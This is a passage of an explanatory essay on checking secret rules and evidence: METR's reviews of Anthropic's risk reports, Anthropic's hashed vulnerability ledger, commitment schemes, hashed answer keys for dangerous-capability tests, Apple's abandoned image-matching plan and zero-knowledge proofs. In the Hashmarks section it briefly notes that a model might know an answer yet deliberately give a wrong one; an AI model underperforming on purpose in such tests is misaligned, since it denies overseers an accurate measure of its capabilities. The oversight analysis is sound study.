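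That review was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

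The public saw little of the basis for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In March, by contrast, it had reported that redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions. METR had much deeper access by the autumn, but outsiders had to trust more of its findings without seeing the evidence.

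### Who chooses the reader

Anthropic selects its own reviewers. Its policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable, so its judgement of a figure close to two determines whether it must let an outsider check that judgement. It has brought in METR anyway, but a company under more pressure might not.

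The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the company's directors, provides a partial check. Since April 2026, it has been able to request a review, and reviewers have needed its approval, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust had not requested a review for the August report and should do so next time.

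When a review is required, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version are justified and whether those redactions affect any disagreement. Reviewers may criticise the company but may not disclose confidential information. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. This makes it riskier to mislead an outsider, because any of those employees could notice and object.

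Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn study but did receive free use of Anthropic's models. The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026 do not mention payment. Even an unpaid reviewer may want to keep its access. Anthropic partly recognises this in its policy, which excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with companies like Anthropic.

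### Whether to trust the reader

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

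The point about revocable authority seems the strongest, because it would hold even if no METR employee had ties to Anthropic. The doubts about independence are harder to settle. METR has published criticism that a reviewer anxious to please would have softened. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had even counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk verdict in each of these sabotage and automated-research reviews, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous.

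METR's freedom to speak has grown. In March Anthropic could veto the whole review, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic could also veto a lighter review in October, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. That month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from the November study, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the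 findings depended on the redacted material.

An outside reader is most useful for judging whether a criterion and the evidence for it are good, because cryptographic methods can't be used to distinguish a sound survey from a poor one. A reader can also check whether a company followed its own rule, to the extent that the company hands over the records. Hidden alternatives are harder to find. METR's checklist asked Anthropic to confirm that it had held back nothing essential, but a dishonest company could falsely confirm this. Access to several companies helps a little, since a reader learns what to ask for. METR had some of this access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the research centres proposed for the US classified benchmark would also have it.

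Timing is a weakness of the reviews so far. METR began its official review of the Opus 4.6 report a day after Anthropic published its conclusions, too late to witness what the company had decided before seeing the results. The delay matters less for Anthropic's main thresholds, which are public and have a public log of changes. For a secret threshold, an outside reader would need to receive a dated copy before testing began.

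## Anthropic's public ledger of hashed findings

A holder that does not want to give anyone a dated copy of a secret text can publish a commitment to it instead. Anthropic has done this since April 2026 for flaws its models find in other people's software. Attackers could use the details before anyone fixes the flaws, so the company first publishes a short hash of each finding and releases the text later. Its public ledger now has more than 7,000 hashes, enough to show where commitments work and where they fail.

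### How a commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash, or to find two texts that share a hash. Anthropic uses SHA-3, a public standard.

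Suppose an agency has a test of 50 hacking tasks and adopts the rule "A model is dangerous if it solves at least 20 of 50 tasks". In January it publishes the hash of that sentence. In June it publishes the sentence itself, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the January hash. If the agency had changed 20 to 25 in the meantime, the hashes would differ.

This version lets an outsider discover the secret in January. An outsider who guesses the form of the sentence, "solves at least *k* of 50 tasks", has only 51 texts to try, because *k* must be a whole number from 0 to 50. The outsider hashes all 51 and sees which one matches. Even with a thousand possible wordings, a laptop can compute all 51,000 hashes in about a second. Using a function that is hard to reverse doesn't prevent this, because the outsider only runs it forwards.

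To prevent this, the agency adds a nonce, a long random string that it keeps secret for now. It publishes

C = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is the hash function, *r* is the nonce and *m* is the text. If the nonce has 256 random bits, the attacker has to search 51 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations instead of 51, far more than any computer could try. To open the commitment, the agency publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute C.

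A commitment must be hiding, meaning that outsiders learn nothing useful about the text from C before the opening. It must also be binding, meaning that the agency cannot find a different nonce and text that give the same C. To cheat, an agency would need two inputs with the same hash. A blind search for such a pair takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 attempts for an *n*-bit hash.

An ambiguous format can break the binding property even when the hash function is sound. Suppose the agency commits to a threshold of 25 by hashing a nonce followed by "25", without fixing the nonce's length. It could later claim that the nonce ended in 2 and the threshold was 5, and the hash would still match. Fixing the nonce's length in advance prevents this.

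### The April hashes

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. The company published hashes of 15 documents so that its other claims could be checked later. Seven are written reports and eight are programs that demonstrate a flaw, including two attacks on web browsers and one that bypasses a smartphone's lock screen.

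Each string is a 224-bit SHA-3 hash of one document. The post does not mention a nonce, which is probably harmless here because nobody could guess a report or an attack program character for character. Carlini and colleagues say the scheme relies on the difficulty of recovering a document from its hash, and add that "for similar reasons" Anthropic could not swap in another document later. But preventing a swap depends on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. For a 224-bit hash, that takes about 2¹¹² attempts, which is well out of reach of any publicly known method.

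According to a footnote, the hashes allow Anthropic to show later that it had certain files in April, but they don't prove anything about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

Outsiders cannot work out when that promise is due, because the post does not give the date Anthropic reported each flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the 135 days ended on 20 August. The post still displayed all 15 hashes on 17 July, but this did not break the promise. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether Anthropic opened the hashes on time, or to have recomputed any of them.

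News of the same flaws from other sources is no substitute for releasing the exact document behind a hash. One of the 15 documents describes a critical flaw, made public that morning, that bypasses certificate checks (the checks a computer makes to confirm whom it is talking to) in a cryptography library. Anthropic's later list of findings includes a complete bypass of certificate checks in the library Botan and a certificate forgery in another, wolfSSL. Either could be the flaw that document describes.

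### From hash to published finding

Anthropic opened its ledger on 22 May. By then it had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a public security mailing list the next day. The ledger uses SHA-3-512, a longer hash than the one in the April post, and applies it to a record in a fixed format instead of a free-form document. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the record's fields, including an identifier, the project's name, the type and location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it, and severity ratings. An entry reveals more as the finding moves through the disclosure process.

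| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a "date committed" |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project, the type of flaw and the full record behind the hash |

As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 7,349 entries. It had disclosed 5,087 findings in 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629. "Disclosed" here means reported to the maintainer, not to the public.

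The dashboard does not give a total for opened entries. The nearest figure is the 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger, compared with 202 in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). If roughly that many were opened, outsiders could check about 3% of the ledger. The 217 fixes are also well short of the 629 patches on the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar mismatch in August, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202 fixes, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully enough.

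Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) is an opened ledger entry for a memory error in a data-compression library. It includes the full record, which a reader can download and hash in seconds to check that the result matches the hash in the ledger. Garrity's articles on the ledger compare its counts, dates and severity ratings but do not mention recomputing hashes.

Six of the record's 15 fields are blank, including those for the flaw's location, the technical details and the steps to reproduce it. The description is a single sentence. A matching hash would show that Anthropic had committed to that sentence, but a reader would still have to judge whether it amounts to a finding.

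None of the fields is a nonce, but each identifier ends in eight characters that look random. If Anthropic draws them from 32 symbols, there are about a trillion possibilities. An attacker would also have to guess the exact wording of the description and the second the record was created. That is ample protection for a paragraph about an unknown flaw. But if the only unknowns were those eight characters and a secret number from 0 to 50, a determined attacker with a few graphics processors could try every combination.

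Sealing the records prevents Anthropic from quietly lowering Claude's severity ratings after maintainers reply, at least for entries whose hashes outsiders had already saved. Each record fixes the rating Claude gave the flaw, and if the outside security firm later changes its own rating, the published finding shows both the old and the new value. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% critical or high, against 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude does not have.

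### Who vouches for the date

A commitment helps show that a text is old only if outsiders know when the hash appeared. In May, Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* described the hash as "published immediately" after an outside firm validated a finding, and Anthropic presented the ledger as a way to prove a finding's "commitment date". But the November version explains that the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company computed the hash or first listed it.

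The change is honest, but it removes most of the date's value. By early September, Garrity had seen only two bulk updates to the ledger. The compression-library entry is dated 9 April, 43 days before the ledger existed. Its reveal is dated 17 August, but outsiders probably could not see it until an update dated 26 August.

The gap matters because a company could learn of a flaw from someone else's patch, write it up and give the entry an earlier date. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but its ledger cannot rule it out. Garrity counted 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them. Independent dates could show whether Anthropic had found them before the patches came out. A flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which the April post described in detail, raises a similar problem. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted in June that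 the ledger omitted it. The November dashboard lists it, but a hash published after a flaw is public cannot show that anyone knew of it earlier.

The usual remedy is an independent timestamp, which proves that the text existed by a certain date. The holder sends the hash, but not the text, to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the result and returns it. Since a service could be dishonest, a careful holder uses several, or publishes the hash somewhere that many people keep copies of, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain.

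Anthropic could do this for the whole ledger at once. With each update, it publishes a checksum, a single hash of all the data behind the page. Because the company issues both the data and the checksum, it could replace both, and only someone who had saved the old ones would know. If someone posted each checksum to an archived mailing list like the one Coopersmith used, the archive would date all 7,349 entries, and outsiders could detect any later change to an earlier edition.

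### Commitments that nobody opens

The ledger also shows how hard it is to rule out selective opening, the trick with the three dated envelopes. The agency could publish 51 hashes in January, one for each possible cut-off, and open the most convenient one in June, and its January timestamp would be genuine.

A public list from which the holder cannot remove anything is a partial defence, since everyone would see 51 hashes where there should be one. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from its ledger, and entries it withdraws stay on the list, marked as withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing its text, outsiders see only a hash and a date, and they may never learn what the text was. The same applies to entries that turn out to duplicate another Anthropic finding. When Anthropic edits the details of a finding, it adds a new entry with a new hash and marks the old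 entry as withdrawn.

In November the ledger had 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates, which together make up 28% of the total. There is an innocent explanation, since a company that runs many copies of a model on the same code will find the same flaw repeatedly. But a less honest company could use the same categories to hide its mistakes, by publishing hashes of thousands of speculative reports, revealing the ones that proved right and withdrawing the rest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) asks how Anthropic accounts for duplicates and withdrawn findings in its claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. EconoTimes explains that Anthropic counts duplicates as real. Unlike a press release, the ledger lets critics see how many entries were withdrawn or marked as duplicates, but it seldom gives the reasons.

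Anthropic can also clear an opening after publication, withholding the report and the record again. Only people who had already downloaded the record can then check it against the hash.

A holder can also decline to open a commitment. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day window and still sealed, with another 168 due within 30 days. The next update came in late August. Anthropic's policy allowed a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and a general right to adjust deadlines. Anthropic told the compression library's maintainer about the finding on the day a patch came out, but did not open the entry until 143 days later. Without an extension or another exception, the entry should have been open by 25 June.

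A hash cannot force the holder to reveal the committed text. Outsiders also can't tell whether an entry is overdue because the flaw is still dangerous, the text is embarrassing or someone has lost the file. Even an honest holder with the right text can't open the commitment after losing the nonce. A holder can reduce these risks by leaving a sealed copy of the text and nonce with an outside party, along with a publication date. Outsiders can also agree in advance to treat failure to open an entry on time as a broken promise.

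Deadlines exist because attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime, so Anthropic has a reason to open entries promptly. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the others. The change applies from 2027, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic shortened its own deadline here, but it could as easily have lengthened it.

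### Opening one part of a text

With a single hash, the holder has to reveal the whole text or nothing, which is awkward when only part of a rule is sensitive. A Merkle tree, a widely used way of combining hashes, lets the holder reveal one part and keep the rest secret.

Suppose the agency's rule has four parts:

- *m*₁: the cut-off is 20 of 50 tasks
- *m*₂: the model gets ten attempts at each task
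- *m*₃: the text of the tasks
- *m*₄: the names of the officials who may grant exceptions

The agency commits to each part with a separate nonce, giving the hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. It hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and then *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ to get the root, which is the only thing it publishes.

Later, a developer complains that the testers gave its model a single attempt at each task. To show what the rule required, the agency releases *m*₂ and its nonce, along with *h*₁ and *h*₃₄. The developer computes *h*₂, combines it with *h*₁ to get *h*₁₂, combines that with *h*₃₄, and compares the result with the root. If they match, the rule did specify ten attempts, and the developer has learned nothing about the cut-off or the tasks. Each doubling of the number of parts adds only one hash to the proof, so opening one part out of 1,024 takes ten extra hashes.

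Each part needs its own nonce. In this example the developer receives *h*₁, the hash of the cut-off, and could find the number by trying 51 texts if the hash didn't include a nonce. The agency should also publish a fixed outline of the tree in advance, such as "part 1 is the cut-off, and there are four parts". Otherwise it could hide several cut-offs in the tree and open the one it preferred.

Anthropic's ledger has a small version of this, because a record can include a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic can then open the record without publishing a working attack, and later prove that a particular program is the one it hashed. The field for this hash is blank in the compression-library record.

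### Hashing the answers to a test

Two years before the Mythos report, *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing hashes for a different purpose. Developers need to find out whether a model knows dangerous things about, say, biological weapons, but an ordinary exam with an answer key would be a guide to the subject. *Hashmarks* proposes publishing the questions in full but the answers only as hashes. A developer puts a question to the model, hashes its answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

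Experts write questions, hash their answers and send both to an auditor. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who send back their own hashed answers. The auditor then discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree, and publishes the rest. Because the auditor never sees a correct answer in plain text, the scheme requires less trust in the auditor, but it still relies on the experts to keep the answers secret.

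Each question must have one unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a small difference in spelling changes the whole hash. The answer should also be hard to guess, since anyone could find the answer to a yes-or-no question in two guesses.

Bricman describes the ways an attacker might recover the answers. The simplest is to try every possible string, or every entry in a list such as the names of common chemicals. As a defence, Bricman proposes a deliberately slow hash function. With the paper's settings, one core of an ordinary processor can make about one guess a minute. Trying a list of 10,000 chemicals would take about a week on one core, or an hour and 40 minutes on a hundred.

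Attackers can also compute the hashes of likely answers in advance and look them up, as password thieves do with rainbow tables. To prevent this, the experts hash each answer together with its question, so an attacker has to start again for every question. The added text, called a salt, must be public because developers need it to check answers. A hashed answer key therefore cannot have the protection that a secret nonce gives a commitment.

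A language model makes guessing more efficient. A model that seldom answers correctly on the first attempt may do so once in a hundred attempts, and an attacker can have it rank the candidates from most to least likely. Bricman concedes that slow hashing and salts are the only defences against this, and that they are meant to make attacks require more computation, not to make them impossible. A more advanced scheme might reveal only the number of correct answers, but an attacker could still change one answer at a time and see whether the total changes.

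Bricman also considers a model that knows an answer but gives a wrong one, which the protocol cannot detect. Bricman is less worried that someone could use the hashes to train a model towards dangerous knowledge, because a hash only shows whether an answer is exactly right, not how close it is.

Slow hashing would barely protect a secret threshold. An attacker making one guess a minute could test all 51 cut-offs in 51 minutes.

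### Committing to a secret threshold

An agency could adopt the basic method at almost no cost. On the day it set a threshold, it would publish a one-line hash, computed from the rule and a secret nonce, and have others timestamp it. The hash would be useful even if the public never saw the threshold. A judge or a congressional committee with security clearance could read the rule and the nonce in private, recompute the hash, and confirm that the rule had not changed since that day. They would have to guard the nonce as carefully as the rule, because anyone who obtained it could find the threshold in at most 51 guesses.

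If every revision to the rule needed a new hash in a permanent public list, outsiders could also see, for example, that an agency had revised its threshold twice in a year, including once during the week it was testing a particular model. They could then ask about those revisions, though the hashes would not show whether the threshold had gone up or down.

Anthropic's ledger benefits from two conditions that a threshold lacks. A flaw usually stops being sensitive some time after the maintainer fixes it, which gives Anthropic a natural time to open the commitment. An agency may use the same threshold for years and has no comparable reason to reveal it. The maintainer also receives the report and can contradict Anthropic about what it contained and when it arrived, while nobody outside the government has a similar role for the NSA's threshold.

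Once the details of a flaw are public, a programmer can also check it directly by running the attack to see whether it works. Revealing the cut-off doesn't let outsiders check the test itself in this way. The agency could also commit to its test logs so that it couldn't rewrite them later, but a tester could still record a false score. A zero-knowledge proof about the sealed score would also depend on the tester having recorded it honestly.

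An agency could also test a model in private, see a score of 23, commit to a cut-off of 25 and then hold the official test. The timestamp would be correct and the order of events would look proper. To prevent this, the agency would have to publish its hash before the developer handed over the model. If the model is already on sale, the agency could use a public random number, drawn after the commitment, to select the official test's tasks from a large sealed pool. The agency could still have rehearsed on the whole pool, but it would not know in advance exactly what the model would score.

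## Apple's hidden image list and proofs about secret rules

A commitment lets outsiders check a secret text once the holder opens it, but some holders never intend to open it. Apple did not plan to reveal its list when it announced in August 2021 that iPhones would compare users' photos with a secret list of known images of child sexual abuse. Users would be able to check that they all had the same list, but not what was on it. A zero-knowledge proof would let a holder prove more about a hidden list or rule, such as that the rule produced a particular decision. Such proofs take very little computation for a comparison of two numbers, but a great deal for a long test of a large AI model.

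### The list and the threshold of 30

The plan covered photos that users uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service. As Apple (2021) described it in a security review, the phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo. Unlike the hash in a commitment, a perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when someone crops or resizes the picture. The phone would compare each photo's hash with those on the list, then encrypt the result and attach it to the upload, so that the phone could not determine whether a photo had matched.

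Apple would not have known which images were on the list either. By its account, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess such images, so Apple would have received only their hashes. To guard against mistakes and political pressure, it would have used a hash only if at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had submitted it independently. It would have encrypted the list and shipped it inside the operating system.

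A perceptual hash sometimes matches an innocent photo, so Apple would act only on accounts with many matches. Apple found three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photos. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate in the test, and aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging any given account. It therefore expected to start with a threshold of 30 matching images.

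Outsiders can check this number. If false matches are independent and an account would have λ of them on average, the chance of *t* matches is

e^(−λ) × λᵗ / *t*!

A library of 100,000 photos would have an average of 0.1 false matches, and a threshold of 8 would meet Apple's target of a one-in-a-trillion risk. With a threshold of 30, a library would need nearly six million photos to reach that risk. The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent, since someone who takes 40 almost identical photos of one scene might get 40 false matches together. A critic could make that argument because Apple published its reasoning and promised to publish the threshold for every version of the system. Apple hid the items on the list but not the threshold, whereas the US government has disclosed neither its cyber tasks nor its threshold for covered frontier models.

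Cryptography as well as company policy would have enforced the threshold. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple used a new variant of private set intersection, a method for finding the items two lists have in common without revealing the rest. In Apple's variant, the server learns the common items only if there are enough of them. The protocol splits a decryption key into shares, which work like points on a line. Two points determine a straight line and one point does not, so a key hidden in the line's slope is safe until someone has both points. With a more complicated curve, the server needs more than 30 points, and each matching photo gives it one.

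Phones would mix in fake results so that Apple could not count an account's matches until they passed the threshold. The server could then open only low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Apple would check these again with a different perceptual hash, and an employee would look at them before the company disabled the account and reported the user.

### What the root hash could not show

With each version of the operating system, Apple would publish a root hash, a single hash that fixed the whole encrypted list. Users could compare it with the root hash of the list on their own phone. If the two matched, Apple had not given that person a special list. Security researchers could also inspect the phone's code to see whether it used only this list and this threshold. For the part of the system that ran on phones, these checks were good evidence that the criterion was fixed in advance,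 the same for everyone, and applied as written.

The root hash did not reveal what the pictures showed. Suppose two governments had each pressed their own child-safety organisation to add the same photo of a protest. The photo would have passed Apple's two-country rule, every user would have received the same list, and all the root hashes would have matched. The root hash would have changed, but it would change with every update, whatever the new entries were. With an ordinary unencrypted list of hashes, a suspicious user could have tested the protest photo. Apple encrypted its list to prevent such tests, because an abuser could have used them to find out which images were safe to keep.

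Apple planned to let outside auditors confirm that it had built the list from the organisations' hashes without adding or removing any. The auditors would not see the images or the raw hashes. Their check would detect tampering by Apple, but not mistakes or dishonesty by both organisations.

For that case Apple relied on its employees. A reviewer who saw a protest photo would recognise that it was not abuse and report nobody, so a planted image would have no effect unless someone also corrupted the reviewers. This safeguard works well against an error or a secret addition, but less well against a government that orders Apple to change both the list and the reviewers' instructions. Apple said it would refuse such orders, but users had no technical way to check that it did.

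Critics focused on this gap. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) identified the main fault as that neither phones nor the public could verify what kind of images Apple was looking for. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of ways to moderate encrypted content, lists as one of the strongest criticisms the fear that Apple would give in to pressure to search for other material. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha had built a similar system at Princeton, and in August 2021 they wrote in the Washington Post that the technology was dangerous. Kulshrestha, Mayer and Scheffler (2022) later told the US government that there was an "urgent need" for research on making such systems accountable.

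Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 and later dropped it. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) quotes the reason Apple gave in August 2023, that the system was "not practically possible to implement without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy" of its users. Few people disputed the cryptography, but users would have had to trust a list they could not see, and a wrong entry could have exposed someone to the police.

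### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Anna is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to her. Ben says they have different colours. Anna puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ben whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, Ben is always right. Otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

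After 20 rounds Anna is convinced, but she still doesn't know which ball is red. She could have written out the whole exchange without Ben, because she knew the right answer to each question before she asked it. A proof is called "zero knowledge" when the verifier could have produced everything she sees by herself. Anna's notes would therefore not convince anyone else, since she and Ben could have made them up. To convince the public, a prover replaces the coin tosses with bits it cannot control, taken from a hash of its own earlier messages, and publishes the result once for everyone to check.

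An agency could use such a proof to show that a hidden score is below a hidden cut-off. Take the invented agency with a cut-off of 40 and a model that scored 31. This time the agency uses a kind of commitment on which outsiders can do arithmetic:

C(*m*, *r*) = *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ

Here *m* is the hidden number, *r* is a nonce, and *g* and *h* are public values in a number system that wraps around at a very large prime, as a clock does at 12. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, and dividing them gives a commitment to the difference. The proof has five steps.

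1. In January the agency publishes a commitment to 40.
2. After the test it publishes a commitment to 31.
3. Anyone can divide the January commitment by the later one, and then by *g*, to get a commitment to 40 − 31 − 1 = 8. Only the agency knows that the hidden number is 8.
4. The agency publishes commitments to the seven binary digits of 8 (0001000), each with a short zero-knowledge proof that it hides either a 0 or a 1.
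5. Anyone can combine the seven digits, giving them the weights 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and check that the result matches the commitment from step 3.

Seven binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 127, so the proof shows that the hidden difference isn't negative. If the model had scored 46, the difference would have been −7. The proof uses arithmetic that wraps round, in which −7 is the same as an enormous positive number that the agency could not write in seven digits. Outsiders learn that the score was below the cut-off without learning either number. A laptop can make or check the proof in a fraction of a second.

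The agency could cheat if it chose *g* and *h* itself, because anyone who knows which power of *g* equals *h* can open a commitment as any number they like. The usual precaution is to derive both values from a public text by a fixed procedure.

If a rule is more complicated than a comparison, a programmer translates it into a long series of additions and multiplications. The prover commits to all the intermediate results, and the proof shows that each one follows from those before it. Modern methods keep the proof short and quick to check, but the prover still has to do work for every step of the calculation.

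### Proving that a committed rule decided the case

Kroll and colleagues combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to achieve procedural regularity, their standard of one pre-set rule for everyone. The official first publishes a commitment C to the rule. For each person, the official feeds the data *x* into the rule *f*, announces the decision *y*, and publishes a proof of the following statement:

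"I know a rule *f* and a nonce *r* such that C = H(*r*, *f*) and *f*(*x*) = *y*."

The person can check the proof against C, the data and the decision without seeing the rule. If the official used a different rule for one applicant, the proof for that applicant would fail. A court could later examine the rule by ordering the official to open C. Cryptographers have proposed similar proofs about sealed court orders.

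Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which gives people from countries with few recent immigrants a chance of a visa. In 2011 the State Department annulled a draw because a programming error had selected mostly people who applied in the first two days. The department found the error itself. Applicants who lost could not tell a fair draw from a broken or rigged one.

In a redesigned lottery, the department would commit to the program, the list of applications and a secret random number before the draw. After applications closed, it would combine the secret number with a public one, perhaps from dice thrown at a ceremony. The department could not control the dice and the dice-throwers would not know the secret number, so neither could pick the winners alone. Every applicant would receive a result with a proof that the committed program had produced it from the committed list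 and the combined number. Applicants could confirm that they had been in the draw without seeing anybody else's data. An AI agency that draws its test tasks from a large secret pool could use the same method to prove that the draw was fair while keeping the tasks hidden.

A dishonest official could still write an unfair rule. The agency could commit in January to a program that uses a cut-off of 60 for one favoured company and 40 for everyone else. Every decision would then come with a valid proof, because the agency would be following the one rule it committed to. To prevent this, the agency would have to prove something more about the program, for instance that its only input is a score, so it never receives the developer's name. Outsiders would have to think of a particular abuse before they could ask for a proof against it.

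The rule must also be written as a program, as it already is in the automated decisions that Kroll and colleagues discuss. The reported definition of a covered frontier model is too vague to turn into one.

### Public checks on a hidden list

Few designers of systems like Apple's had considered how users might check the server. Scheffler and Mayer found 82 proposals for moderating encrypted content in which users had to rely on a promise or on data held by the server. About half mentioned a need for transparency, but only four, including Apple's, described a concrete way to provide it.

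*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols for publicly verifying systems that check images against a hidden list. The paper describes them as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems, but says that technology alone cannot settle whether to trust the list or the software.

One protocol lets outside groups certify the list with a threshold signature. Each group holds a share of a signing key, and a set number of groups, say four out of five, must take part to produce a valid signature. The phone checks a single signature and refuses any list without one. This should barely affect the user, since the check happens once for each update. A government would have to win over four groups instead of two, and the groups could be in countries that seldom agree. The signature shows that the groups approved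 the list, which is useful only if they examined it.

Having several institutes read one set of tasks and sign it jointly may suit secret AI tests better than Apple's rule that an image must appear on lists from two countries. Lists of abuse images overlap because the same pictures circulate everywhere, but two institutes that write hacking tasks independently will rarely write the same one, so a test built under Apple's rule would be almost empty. With joint signing, a developer would know that no single agency had slipped in a task to fail a particular company.

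Another protocol lets the holder prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list. In one version, the holder scrambles every entry with a secret key and publishes the scrambled list. When a human-rights group asks about a protest photo, the holder scrambles that photo's hash with the same key and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it used the right key. The group can then check that the scrambled hash is not on the published list, without learning anything about the entries that are.

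The holder can get round a proof that a protest photo is not on the list by adding a different photo of the same protest. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to a picture, but the other photo will have a different hash, so the proof would not cover it. The group also has to know which photos to ask about. If it asks about a thousand and the holder supplies 999 proofs, the group can infer that the remaining photo is on the list, so an honest holder has to decide beforehand which requests it will answer. For an AI test, a developer could ask for proof that none of the secret tasks is an exact copy of one in a public collection, where a rival might have practised on it, but a lightly reworded copy would pass that check.

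The last protocol ensures that users whose lawful photos the system wrongly matched eventually learn of the error. Under Apple's plan, a user would not have been told that a reviewer had looked at 31 of their private photos and found them harmless. A delayed notice gives that user grounds for complaint, and the public would learn from enough complaints that the list or the hash was faulty. This helps with the hardest question about a secret criterion, which is whether it is any good. A similar rule could require an agency to tell a developer, after a fixed delay, that its model had been flagged in error.

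### What proofs about AI models cost

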